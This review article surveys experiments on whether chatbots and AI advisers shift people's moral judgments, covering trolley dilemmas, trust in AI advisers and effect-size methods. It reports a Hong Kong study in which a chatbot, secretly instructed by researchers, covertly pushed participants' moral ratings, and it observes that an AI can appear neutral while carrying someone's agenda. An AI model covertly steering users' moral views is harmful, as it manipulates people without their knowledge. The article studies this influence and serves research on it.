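# Can AI systems persuade people on moral questions? Evidence from interactive and scenario-based studies

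## What it means to change someone's mind on a moral question

Researchers who study moral persuasion by AI ask whether talking with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people think is right or wrong, by how much, and for how long. They draw on moral philosophy for theories of right and wrong and on social psychology for ways to measure whether a view has changed. The subject has become more pressing as people have begun to bring chatbots their private questions as well as their office work. The experiments are recent, and researchers do not always use the same word to mean the same thing, so the basic terms need careful definition.

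Suppose a woman is asked how wrong it is for a manager to promote a relative who is bad at her job, and she rates it 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. She discusses the question with a chatbot for five minutes, then rates it 6. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read a one-sentence case supplied by the researchers, rated how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot, and rated the act again. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push their rating up or down.

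The woman's one-point drop is a change in a moral judgment, a verdict on whether one particular act is right, wrong or acceptable. It is little evidence about her moral inclination, which is a general tendency across many cases, such as giving weight to rules or to outcomes. Her attitude to a public issue may not change at all. She can think this manager did less wrong than she first supposed and still want a law against officials hiring their relatives. Her conduct, such as whether she would hire her own nephew if he applied for a job, is also a separate matter.

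In practice, these do not always change together. In the Hong Kong experiment, ratings of wrongness moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, while ratings of deserved punishment moved only weakly and inconsistently, although both concerned the same act by the same manager. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of dilemmas with a model built to reason from outcomes. The participants came to weigh outcomes more heavily themselves, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of that shift on support for any of 11 policies, including compulsory organ donation and a ban on private firearms. They had expected this because two people who both care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

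### Rules, outcomes and the trolley

To find out whether someone gives more weight to rules or to outcomes, a researcher needs cases in which the two conflict. The best-known pair comes from philosophy. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off the bridge into its path, which will kill him but save the five.

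On an outcome-based view, the bystander should pull the switch and should also push the man, because one death is better than five. This is the answer of utilitarianism, the theory that morality is a matter of producing the greatest overall well-being. Rule-based, or deontological, answers start from duties and prohibitions that hold even where breaking them would do more good, and a rule against killing forbids the push. Rule-based thinkers disagree about the switch. Some reject it too, while others allow it because the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, whereas the push uses a man's body as the means. Lyu and colleagues give a modern version in which a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash might steer to minimise casualties, or might follow a rule never to sacrifice its passenger or a pedestrian on purpose.

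Psychologists use the two labels for tendencies in ordinary people, who need not hold either theory. Deontological inclination is the tendency to reject harmful acts because they break a moral rule. Utilitarian inclination is the tendency to accept or reject acts according to their overall consequences. A person can be strong or weak in both. Someone who refuses to push the man may have a strong rule against killing or may simply not care much about five strangers, and researchers can't tell which from the refusal alone. They therefore use a calculation called process dissociation to estimate the two inclinations separately from answers to many dilemmas.

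The trolley cases and the sentence about the manager are all vignettes, short written cases that participants judge. Vignettes are easy to use, and every participant sees the same facts. But the researchers stipulate those facts, and participants may not believe them. Someone who doubts that a man's body would stop a trolley may refuse to push him for a reason that has nothing to do with rules. Lyu and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work.

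### Persuasion, deference, compliance, internalization

Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* summarises an account by the communication scholar O'Keefe, in which persuasion is a deliberate and successful attempt to change another person's mental state by communicating with them, where they have some freedom to resist. Their behaviour may or may not change as a result. Someone who lends her flatmate a textbook under threat of eviction is a borderline case, because it is doubtful how free she was to resist.

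Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, define persuasion differently, as any intentional effort to influence opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether or not it works. They divide it into rational persuasion, which openly engages the other person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits that reasoning, for instance through deception. The choice of what to count has large effects on the results. They ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings. Among the eight tests they judged reliable, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The study had no human participants, so this figure isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a good reason not to assume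 that a persuasion score from one set-up applies to another.

Both definitions include intention, which is hard to apply when the persuader is a chatbot. In the Hong Kong experiment, the researchers who wrote the instructions clearly intended to persuade. In everyday use, there may be no one who intends to change the user's mind, and *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) criticizes earlier work for concentrating on models explicitly told to persuade and overlooking ordinary conversations. "Influence" is a safer word than "persuasion" when no one intends to persuade.

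A person can also come to agree without being moved by any argument. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. A user defers to the app if she adopts its answer, and keeps believing it, because the app gave it. If she sees the reason for the answer and from then on holds the view for that reason, she is no longer deferring, even though the app prompted the change. Howell is much less troubled by someone who relies on an adviser only for facts. The woman in the example might take the chatbot's word that family hires rarely damage a firm and then do the moral weighing herself. A drop from 7 to 6 is consistent with all of these cases.

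A person may give a different answer to a moral question without having changed her mind. In the 1950s, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished compliance, which is answering as expected while privately unchanged, from internalization, which is accepting the new view as one's own. Kelman (2006) recalls in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that he first saw this difference among seventh-grade pupils. He gave them a message about comic books that went against their opinions, then asked them to write essays giving their own views. He pressed some pupils hard to side with the message, with strong encouragement and a guaranteed reward, and left others much freer. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but separate questionnaires given before and after showed that the freer pupils' attitudes had changed most.

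A later experiment by Kelman tested this distinction. Black college freshmen heard one of several taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation, then filled in three questionnaires under different conditions. When the speaker's power came from control over rewards and penalties, the students expressed agreement only when he could observe their answers. When it came from his credibility, they expressed agreement whether or not he could observe them. Kelman took dependence on being observed as the mark of compliance. He also described a middle process, identification, in which a person adopts a view to keep up a relationship that matters to them. Deference differs from compliance because a person who defers can sincerely believe the answer and would repeat it in private, even though she could not say why it is right.

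### What a stranger needs to know about the experiments

People's views drift on their own, and people who choose to consult a chatbot may differ from people who do not. Randomly assigning people to chatbots deals with the second problem, because the groups then differ at the start only by chance. A later difference too large to be explained by chance must come from what happened to them in between. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to a model built on rules or one built on outcomes.

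A control condition shows how much judgments drift without the influence under study. In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues had an additional group judge the same dilemmas alone. That comparison can't rule out that any conversation about the dilemmas would have shifted people, so it helps that the researchers could also compare two models with opposed principles. Teng and colleagues compared each participant with herself. Participants rated each of eight cases before and after a conversation, and for four of the cases the conversation was about something harmless, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. This design controls for the effects of chatting with a machine and of answering the same question twice, but not for the effect of five minutes of undirected thought about the manager.

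Ratings before and after an attempt at persuasion let researchers track change within one person, but they have two problems. The first is regression to the mean, in which extreme first ratings tend to be less extreme the second time even if nothing has influenced the person. The second is the demand effect, a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researchers want. Someone who rates the manager at 7, listens to five minutes of reasons for leniency and then gets the same question again can probably guess what the researchers are interested in. Teng and colleagues excluded psychology students from their sample out of concern about such expectations.

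The size of a change needs a common yardstick, since one researcher may use a 9-point scale and another a 7-point scale. The usual choice is Cohen's d, a difference between averages expressed in standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Say that people who judge the manager alone give an average rating of 7, people who have talked with a chatbot give an average of 6, and the standard deviation in both groups is 2. Then

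d = (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5,

or half a standard deviation. Many authors call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary: an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

Researchers use the same name, d, for effect sizes calculated in different ways. When the same people answer twice, a researcher can divide the average change by the spread of the individual changes instead of the spread of the ratings. If the average rating falls from 7 to 6 and nearly everyone drops by about a point, the changes might have a standard deviation of only 1, which makes d 1.0 even though the shift is still one point on the scale. A large d from a before-and-after study may therefore describe a small movement that many people share, so the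 raw ratings are worth checking too.

### How people meet the AI, and how researchers measure the change

Work on AI and moral views comes in four kinds. In conceptual work, philosophers and psychologists argue about what AI advice would do to moral thinking, without collecting data. In imagined-use studies, people say how they would regard or use AI advice, but don't converse with an AI. In static studies, everyone in a condition reads the same prewritten AI text and cannot reply. In live studies, participants converse with an AI model that responds to what they write or say.

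When participants read a fixed text, the researcher knows exactly which words each of them saw. As Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, in a live exchange each thing the participant says changes what the chatbot says next, and the researcher, who has typically written at most a short paragraph of instructions, doesn't directly control where the conversation goes. Live exchanges are closer to ordinary use, but no two participants receive quite the same treatment, which makes it harder to tell what persuaded them.

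All this concerns how people meet the AI. How researchers measure the change is a separate choice, and either choice leaves the other open. With the manager's case, and a real cash bonus as an invented test of conduct, the combinations look like this:

| How people meet the AI | Measured with a vignette | Measured in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined use | Picture a chatbot's advice, then rate the manager | Picture the advice, then split a real bonus between a friend and a stranger who worked harder |
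| Static | Read a fixed paragraph of advice, then rate the manager | Read the paragraph, then split the bonus |
| Live | Discuss the case with a chatbot, then rate the manager | Discuss the case, then split the bonus |

Other measures, such as ratings of a proposed law, fall between the two columns. Wardle and colleagues observe that most experiments on persuasion by language models rely on surveys taken shortly before and after the exchange. They want persuasion to be defined more broadly, to include behaviour and lasting beliefs.

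"Scenario-based" can describe either how people encounter the AI or how a study measures their views. Lyu and colleagues use it in the first sense. They write that earlier researchers mostly asked participants to imagine a model or showed them static messages, which left its persuasive power uncertain. Their own participants conversed with a model, in nearly 16,000 exchanges, but the study measured their views before and after with 20 hypothetical dilemmas, which are also scenarios. The Hong Kong experiment likewise had participants judge a one-sentence vignette before and after a live conversation. From here on, "scenario-based" refers only to imagined-use and static-message studies, and "vignette" refers to the written cases that people judge. A live conversation may well be a better test of how a chatbot can affect a person's views, but it does not make a rating of an imaginary manager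 evidence of how the rater would treat her own nephew.

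## Predictions from theory and from what people say about AI advice

Before researchers tested live conversations between people and language models, they had to predict the effect from older research on how people respond to moral argument and how they feel about machines in moral roles. Lyu and colleagues found support in that research for two opposite predictions. A chatbot might barely change people's moral views, because they hold them too firmly and don't trust a machine on moral questions. Or it might persuade people unusually well, because it seems to have nothing to gain from them and can argue a position consistently for as long as they like.

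### Do moral views respond to argument?

The pessimistic prediction draws heavily on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2001 argument that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, and that people usually construct their reasons afterwards. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which someone admits to having no reasons left for a judgment but still holds it. The usual example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Many people call it wrong, and still do after an interviewer has answered each of their reasons. If a judgment doesn't rest on reasons, a chatbot is unlikely to change it by supplying better ones.

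Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) write that dumbfounding "purportedly" occurs, and they explain it in terms of reasons. Haidt's theory also leaves room for persuasion. He thought people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition in private, but that someone else can shift it by prompting a rival intuition, for instance by describing the same act from the victim's side. The theory doesn't rule out a chatbot doing the same.

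*Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading reasons changes people's moral decisions. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both, and then decided again. People who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small, and most people kept their decision regardless of which reasons they read. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably, which the researchers think partly explains why they rarely switched. In later work on political issues, Stanley reported that many participants who kept their position became more confident in it after considering reasons for both sides.

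This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reverse a verdict with a set of reasons, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. Participants chose between two options, so a test of this kind would miss a shift too small to change someone's side, such as a woman's rating of the nepotistic manager dropping from 7 to 6. The reasons were also fixed, so participants' objections went unanswered. More sustained argument may do better. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on questions such as abortion and eating meat.

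### Machines that decide and machines that advise

The other reason for pessimism is that people say they don't want machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports studies in which online participants from the United States and Canada read short descriptions of a life-and-death or parole decision. Each participant read that either a person or a computer would make the decision, then rated how acceptable that was on a scale from 1 to 5.

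| Decision | Person decides | Machine decides | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

These gaps are large, and the last row is the most informative because participants objected to the machine even when its choice had turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute the objection partly to a belief that machines lack a full mind. Participants gave the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency, the capacity to think and plan, but only 1.20 for experience, the capacity to feel. The human board scored above 3.6 on both. Yet when the researchers gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim emotions, people rated it somewhat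 more able to feel but did not find its role significantly more acceptable. The link between perceived feeling and acceptance may therefore be less simple than the ratings suggest.

All of this concerns machines that make decisions, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel still decides for herself. One small study by Bigman and Gray comes closer to her situation. They asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Most (64) wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, while 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer. Bigman and Gray call the study relatively inconclusive, and they did not ask whether the recommendation should influence the doctor.

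Competence also matters, at least when people can compare decision-makers. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. This advantage disappeared when each participant rated only one decision-maker. It is also harder to give a success rate for advice on whether to report a friend than for surgery, because people may disagree about what success would be.

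### Why a machine might persuade

Lyu and colleagues present an optimistic case based on why people resist moral persuasion. People's moral principles are tied to their wider values, and they may suspect that anyone trying to change those principles has a hidden agenda. If they do, they become defensive and stop listening. A language model seems to have no agenda, so people may attend to its argument instead of wondering about the speaker's motives.

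Their other reason is that models are skilled at moral reasoning. Moral dilemmas require people to compare courses of action, imagine variations on the case, and follow a principle to its consequences without contradicting themselves. A model can do this at length, give an example that suits a person's objection, and then answer the next objection. The 2018 experiments used fixed reasons, which could not be developed further or tailored to a person's objections.

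These were reasonable guesses from research on human persuaders, but each could be wrong. Arguments without emotional force may not change moral judgments, as the pessimists argued. An AI can also seem neutral when it isn't, as the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment did. If people lower their guard because an AI seems to have no motive, they will do so even when someone behind it has one.

### Designs for an artificial moral adviser

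Philosophers had meanwhile been asking what a machine that gave moral advice should be like. Much of this work follows the model in Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They start from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. On Firth's theory, roughly, an act is right if such an observer, knowing all the relevant facts, would approve of it. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the three traits for their AI adviser but drop the idea that one verdict holds for everybody, and base its advice on the user's own principles and values instead.

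If the woman judging the manager's case has told the adviser that she values both loyalty to family and fair treatment at work, it would look at the facts, point out which of her values the promotion conflicts with, and perhaps remind her that she condemned a similar favour last month. She could then revise her verdict on the manager, or decide that fairness matters less to her than she had claimed. Philosophers call the end point of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium. It is narrow when her principles and her judgments about cases fit together, and wide when she has also tested them against rival theories and her other beliefs. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such help would respect and even strengthen her autonomy.

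An adviser of this kind is supposed to change people's judgments, and the change is acceptable because the standard comes from the user. The models that Lyu and colleagues built instead applied a moral theory of their own with every participant. Commercial chatbots may end up more like these models. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) doubt that the personalised version fits how developers would build and release such systems in practice.

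Later proposals differ in how much they would have the machine do. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) surveys designs that would intervene to reduce a user's bias, designs that would question her Socratically, and one that would take over moral decisions entirely. Critics of the detached, consistent adviser object that moral values shift with experience and culture, so the machine has no stable set of principles to apply. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes this criticism and the remedy its proponents favour, an adviser that prompts reflection and leaves the verdict to the user. Other philosophers worry that a user who habitually relies on such advice may lose practice at judging for herself or stop contributing to her community's moral thinking.

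*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reviews evidence on whether AI makes people behave worse, and distinguishes four roles it can play. As a role model, a machine behaves in some way and people copy it. As an adviser, it recommends something. As a partner, it joins a person in the wrongdoing, and as a delegate, it does the wrong on the person's behalf. For example, an employee who pads his expenses might have copied an automated system, followed a chatbot's suggestion, worked out the false figures with one, or told a program to get him as much money as possible and not asked how it would do so.

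The review concluded that machines acting as role models or advisers did not yet seem to corrupt people more than other people do. It raised more concern about machines acting as partners or delegates, because people can profit from what these machines do while continuing to think well of themselves. This conclusion concerns people's conduct rather than their moral beliefs. An employee who delegates his expenses to a machine may still believe that padding them is as wrong as he did before. The review also dates from the year before ChatGPT appeared, when most people had not used an AI adviser that could argue back.

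### What people say about trusting an AI adviser

Myers and Everett provide the most detailed evidence on trust, from four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants considered two dilemmas. One was a footbridge-type dilemma, about either smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar or ramming a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up. The other was a switch-type dilemma, such as whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

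Participants gave their own verdict, then read an adviser's recommendation with a short justification that appealed either to the greater good or to a duty not to kill. The advisers were human experts for half the participants and AI systems for the other half, but the justifications were the same. Participants then rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following an AI's advice. In the footbridge-type cases, they also trusted advisers less, whether human or AI, when the advisers endorsed the sacrifice. Whether participants already agreed with the advice mattered a great deal. In these cases, the test statistic was 321 for agreement and 13 for the difference between human and AI advisers. Agreement helped AI advisers less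 than human ones, because participants who agreed with an AI were less likely to expect to agree with it next time.

A second experiment, with 1,030 people, replaced the switch-type cases with choices between helping strangers and helping people closer to home, such as whether to give money to a malaria charity or towards a guide dog for a child at their son's school. Participants again trusted the AI adviser less than the human one. The coefficient for having a human adviser was 0.29, close to the 0.3 that Myers and Everett had described as small to medium when planning the sample. This suggests moderate distrust, much smaller than the gaps Bigman and Gray found for machines that make decisions. Participants were also more surprised when an AI gave rule-based advice.

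The last two experiments, with 189 and 377 people, dropped the labels. Participants saw how several unnamed advisers responded as details of a dilemma changed, rated them, and guessed which was the machine. In the larger experiment, one of the four advisers always favoured killing an innocent colleague to save the rest from a bomb, and 48.5% of participants chose that adviser as the most likely to be the AI. Participants had the most trust in the adviser who always rejected the killing. They had the least trust in the one who changed its answer when the man in the story became a woman but not when the number of lives at stake rose from five to about a thousand.

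This complicates the optimistic prediction. People may believe that a machine has no personal motive and still expect it to lean towards saving the most lives, which is a moral view and an unpopular one in these dilemmas.

The experiments show how people in one country regard an adviser described in a few lines, and what they expect it to recommend. They don't show whether the advice changed anyone's judgment, because participants gave their own judgment only once. In the first two experiments they gave it before seeing the adviser's recommendation, and in the other two after seeing all the advisers. Agreement with the adviser also had a strong effect on trust. If people trust an adviser largely because it said what they already thought, low trust mainly reflects initial disagreement, and we can't infer from it that the advice would fail to persuade them.

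### From distrust to resistance

People say they distrust moral advice from AI. We can conclude from this that the advice won't persuade them only if the distrust is real, persists when they receive actual advice, and prevents the advice from influencing them.

Like the British experiments, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, in this case among 6,896 people in 12 countries. But people can trust one adviser less than another and still trust both. They can also think well of the advice itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 with those of the New York Times ethics columnist. The 187 participants, who included scholars and clergy, did not rate either source's answers as significantly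 more useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when choosing directly between the two. That modest majority suggests that people are not generally repelled by moral advice from machines.

The distrust persists after people have seen the advice. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet the AI's advice persuaded them just as much. Across the 12 countries, people also tended to shift their judgments towards the AI's advice despite trusting it less. People who talked with Lyu and colleagues' models shifted their views as well. The prediction therefore fails because it assumes that distrust stops advice from working. Lower trust may still reduce an AI adviser's influence in some settings, but the prediction required it to remove nearly all of that influence.

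This can happen when people separate an argument from its source. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, collected comments from participants who had received a robot's advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them described following the robot blindly, and those who went along with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have decided for those reasons or come up with them afterwards, as Haidt would suspect.

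## Studies in which people read a chatbot's moral advice

Researchers can test whether people follow a machine's advice because of its reasons by giving two groups the same recommendation and removing the reasons for one group. This requires a fixed text, so it suits static studies. An early experiment of this kind took place three weeks after ChatGPT's release, and several researchers have since built on it.

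### Contradictory advice from an early ChatGPT

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT on 14 December 2022, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each.

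A week later, the researchers ran an online experiment with people living in the United States, which took about five minutes. Each participant judged either the switch case or the footbridge case after reading a screenshot of one of the six answers, which discussed in general terms whether to sacrifice one life to save five. In half the conditions, the researchers named ChatGPT as the source and described it as a chatbot that uses deep learning to talk like a human. In the other half, they removed every reference to ChatGPT and attributed the same words to a moral adviser. They randomly assigned participants to one of 24 conditions, which combined two cases, two directions of advice, three answers in each direction and two sources.

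In the footbridge case, 63% of participants approved of pushing the man when ChatGPT advised it, and 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the advice was attributed to the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Most people ordinarily reject the push, but a short screenshot advising it produced a majority in favour. The advice also shifted answers in the switch case, whether participants thought it came from ChatGPT or the moral adviser.

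Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice had almost the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, which is a generous reading of the footbridge results. In that case, the gap between the two directions of advice was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral adviser, and the p-value for the difference was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The ChatGPT label may therefore have weakened the advice a little, but people clearly still followed it.

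The researchers also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. At least some participants, however, had adopted the view they were advised to take and mistaken it for one they already held. Because the advice was assigned at random, the answers that participants said they would have given without it should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, those answers leaned towards the side the advice had taken, in both cases and with both sources. The 80% figure alone doesn't prove that participants were mistaken, because a 38-point gap between the groups could arise if the advice changed about 19% of minds in each, leaving 81% who would have answered the same way without it. Participants were also more willing to see influence in others, since only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without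 advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the rest.

Krügel and colleagues worried that ChatGPT would corrupt moral judgment, since a user could get opposite advice by rewording a question. This worry is now partly out of date, because the same researchers later reported that ChatGPT had come to recognise the trolley problem reliably and no longer took a side on it. Researchers are still testing whether models are consistent on less famous problems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a method for checking whether models' verdicts on everyday quarrels change with how the story is told or with the required answer format.

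### Taking the argument away

The six answers all came with reasons, so the first experiment couldn't show whether the reasons were what persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They ran the experiment in May 2023 and posted the results in January 2025. They used only the footbridge case and two of the six earlier answers, one for each side. For half the participants, they deleted the sentences that gave reasons and left the recommendation unchanged. They also varied the direction of the advice and the source participants were told it came from, which made eight conditions, and analysed responses from 1,269 people.

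| Source named | Reasons given | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Advice without an argument changed people's answers as much as advice with one, which suggests that the arguments weren't what convinced them. ChatGPT's advice had an even larger effect without reasons, although the differences between advice with and without reasons were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each comparison, a large benefit from reasons would probably have shown up.

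This is some evidence against the optimistic prediction that language models would persuade because they are good at moral argument, but it doesn't show that reasons never matter. The reasons here were short, and the researchers had described ChatGPT's arguments in the first experiment as not particularly deep. A reader of the footbridge case who is told only that she should save the five can also see why, because she already knows they will die if she does nothing. The deleted sentences may have added little that she could not work out for herself. A fairer test of argument would use a chatbot that introduced a fact or comparison she had never considered.

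Another explanation, from Krügel and colleagues, is that a dilemma forces people into an unpleasant choice between two bad options, and any advice offers an easy way out. As support, they cite ratings from 0 to 6 that participants gave after making their judgments. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with reasons (3.95) than without (3.29), so they had noticed the argument, yet they were no more likely to follow the advice.

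People who had followed advice that came with reasons rated it as more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT (4.31) than to the moral adviser (3.79), although the wording was identical. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers interpret this as rationalisation, in which people who had followed a source without much authority told themselves that its advice made good sense. Haidt's account of moral reasoning would predict something similar. But the researchers did not measure how distressing participants found the choice, or whether the advice relieved them. People in 2023 may also have expected little from a chatbot and been impressed by a competent paragraph. Some participants may simply have given the answer on their screen, which would make the result a demand effect.

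Whatever the right explanation is, the researchers could rule out the obvious one only because they used a fixed text. They could delete the argument and know that nothing else had changed, which would not be possible in a live conversation. A fixed text also let them test the effect of the source label alone. Advice from real people and chatbots differs in style, length and opinion, but participants in these experiments read the same words whether the label named a human adviser or a chatbot.

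Fixed replies also let researchers separate a verdict from the values behind it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. A reply could recommend keeping the time because being present matters, or because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer. It could also recommend the promotion because the money is a way of caring for the children. When participants picked an adviser to consult, they most often (40%) chose the one that reasoned from their own values to the opposite decision. The experiment measured which adviser people wanted, not whether the advice changed their judgments, but researchers could use the same replies to test that.

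### What people would have said without advice

Neither experiment by Krügel and colleagues had a group that received no advice. Both compared people who read advice for the sacrifice with people who read advice against it, so they show the difference between the two groups but not how much each kind of advice changed people's judgments. For example, 63% of people approved of pushing the man after reading advice in favour, compared with 25% after reading advice against it. If 25% would have approved without any advice, the advice in favour accounted for the whole difference. If 44% would have approved, each kind of advice shifted approval by 19 points. This matters because a chatbot that can only reinforce a common view is less worrying than one that can reverse it.

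Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with a total of 1,925 people in Japan. In the first, 111 people judged the cases without advice, and 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and 22.5% in the footbridge case. In the second, 1,814 other people each made one decision after reading advice written by GPT-4. The advice favoured one option or the other, and Ikeda attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an expert. Eight students had rated how persuasive the texts were beforehand, so that Ikeda could choose equally persuasive ones for each side.

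In the switch case, answers moved toward the advice, whether it seemed to come from ChatGPT or an expert. In the footbridge case, where Krügel and colleagues had found their largest effects, Ikeda found no significant difference between any of the advised groups and the unadvised one.

Ikeda also tested two decisions outside the usual moral dilemmas, and some of those answers stayed put as well:

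- One group chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. Advice from ChatGPT to wait had an effect, but its advice to take the smaller sum now did not. Advice from an expert worked in both directions.
- Another group chose between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Advice to choose the man made more people choose him, while advice to choose the woman did little.

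The surgeon result may simply reflect how few people the advice to choose the woman could persuade, since only 21.6% of unadvised people chose the man. That can't explain the footbridge result, because more than three-quarters of the unadvised group rejected the push, so advice in favour of it could have changed many answers. Ikeda suggests that logical advice has little effect on judgments that come from strong negative feelings, and that Japanese people may be especially hard to talk out of such feelings.

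A later Japanese experiment makes the cultural part of that explanation less likely. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over judge both trolley cases on a scale from 1 to 6. Each person then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged the case again. In the switch case, 32% switched sides of the scale, and in the footbridge case 37% (48 people) did. Only 35 of the 130 participants had initially approved of pushing the man, so at least 13 of those 48 must have moved towards approving it.

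Unlike Krügel and colleagues, Tamura and colleagues recorded each participant's initial judgment, but they had no group that judged the cases twice without reading a counterargument. A move from 3 (somewhat inappropriate) to 4 (somewhat appropriate) counts as a reversal, and some people near the middle of the scale would cross the midpoint on a second try anyway. An experimenter also sat with each participant, reminded them of their first answer and then showed them why it might be wrong, so at least some participants probably felt pressure to reconsider.

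Ikeda's baseline has weaknesses too. The 111 people who got no advice answered a few weeks earlier than the advised groups and did all four tasks, while each advised participant did only one. Participants were not randomly assigned to receive advice. With a group this small, the 50.5% baseline could easily be off by nine points either way.

### Rules worked better than outcomes

These experiments needed a group that received no advice, and the first study in Wolff's (2026) University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, had one. Wolff recruited 1,168 people, mostly students, and randomly assigned them to advice from an AI, advice from a human expert, or no advice. Participants worked through nine cases, ranging from a choice between a train and a bus to life-and-death dilemmas. For each case, the advised groups read a few sentences, written with ChatGPT, recommending one option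 and giving reasons. The recommendation was randomly chosen to be rule-based or outcome-based. Wolff dropped one case from the analysis because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

Wolff reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a choice with and without advice. The odds are the chance that someone makes the choice divided by the chance that they don't, and a ratio of 1 means the advice had no effect. Rule-based advice from the AI had an odds ratio of 1.75 for choosing the rule-based option, which corresponds to a rise from about 42% to 56% for a typical participant and case. The ratio for the same advice from a human expert was 1.78. Outcome-based advice had little effect, with ratios of 0.98 for the AI and 1.09 for the human.

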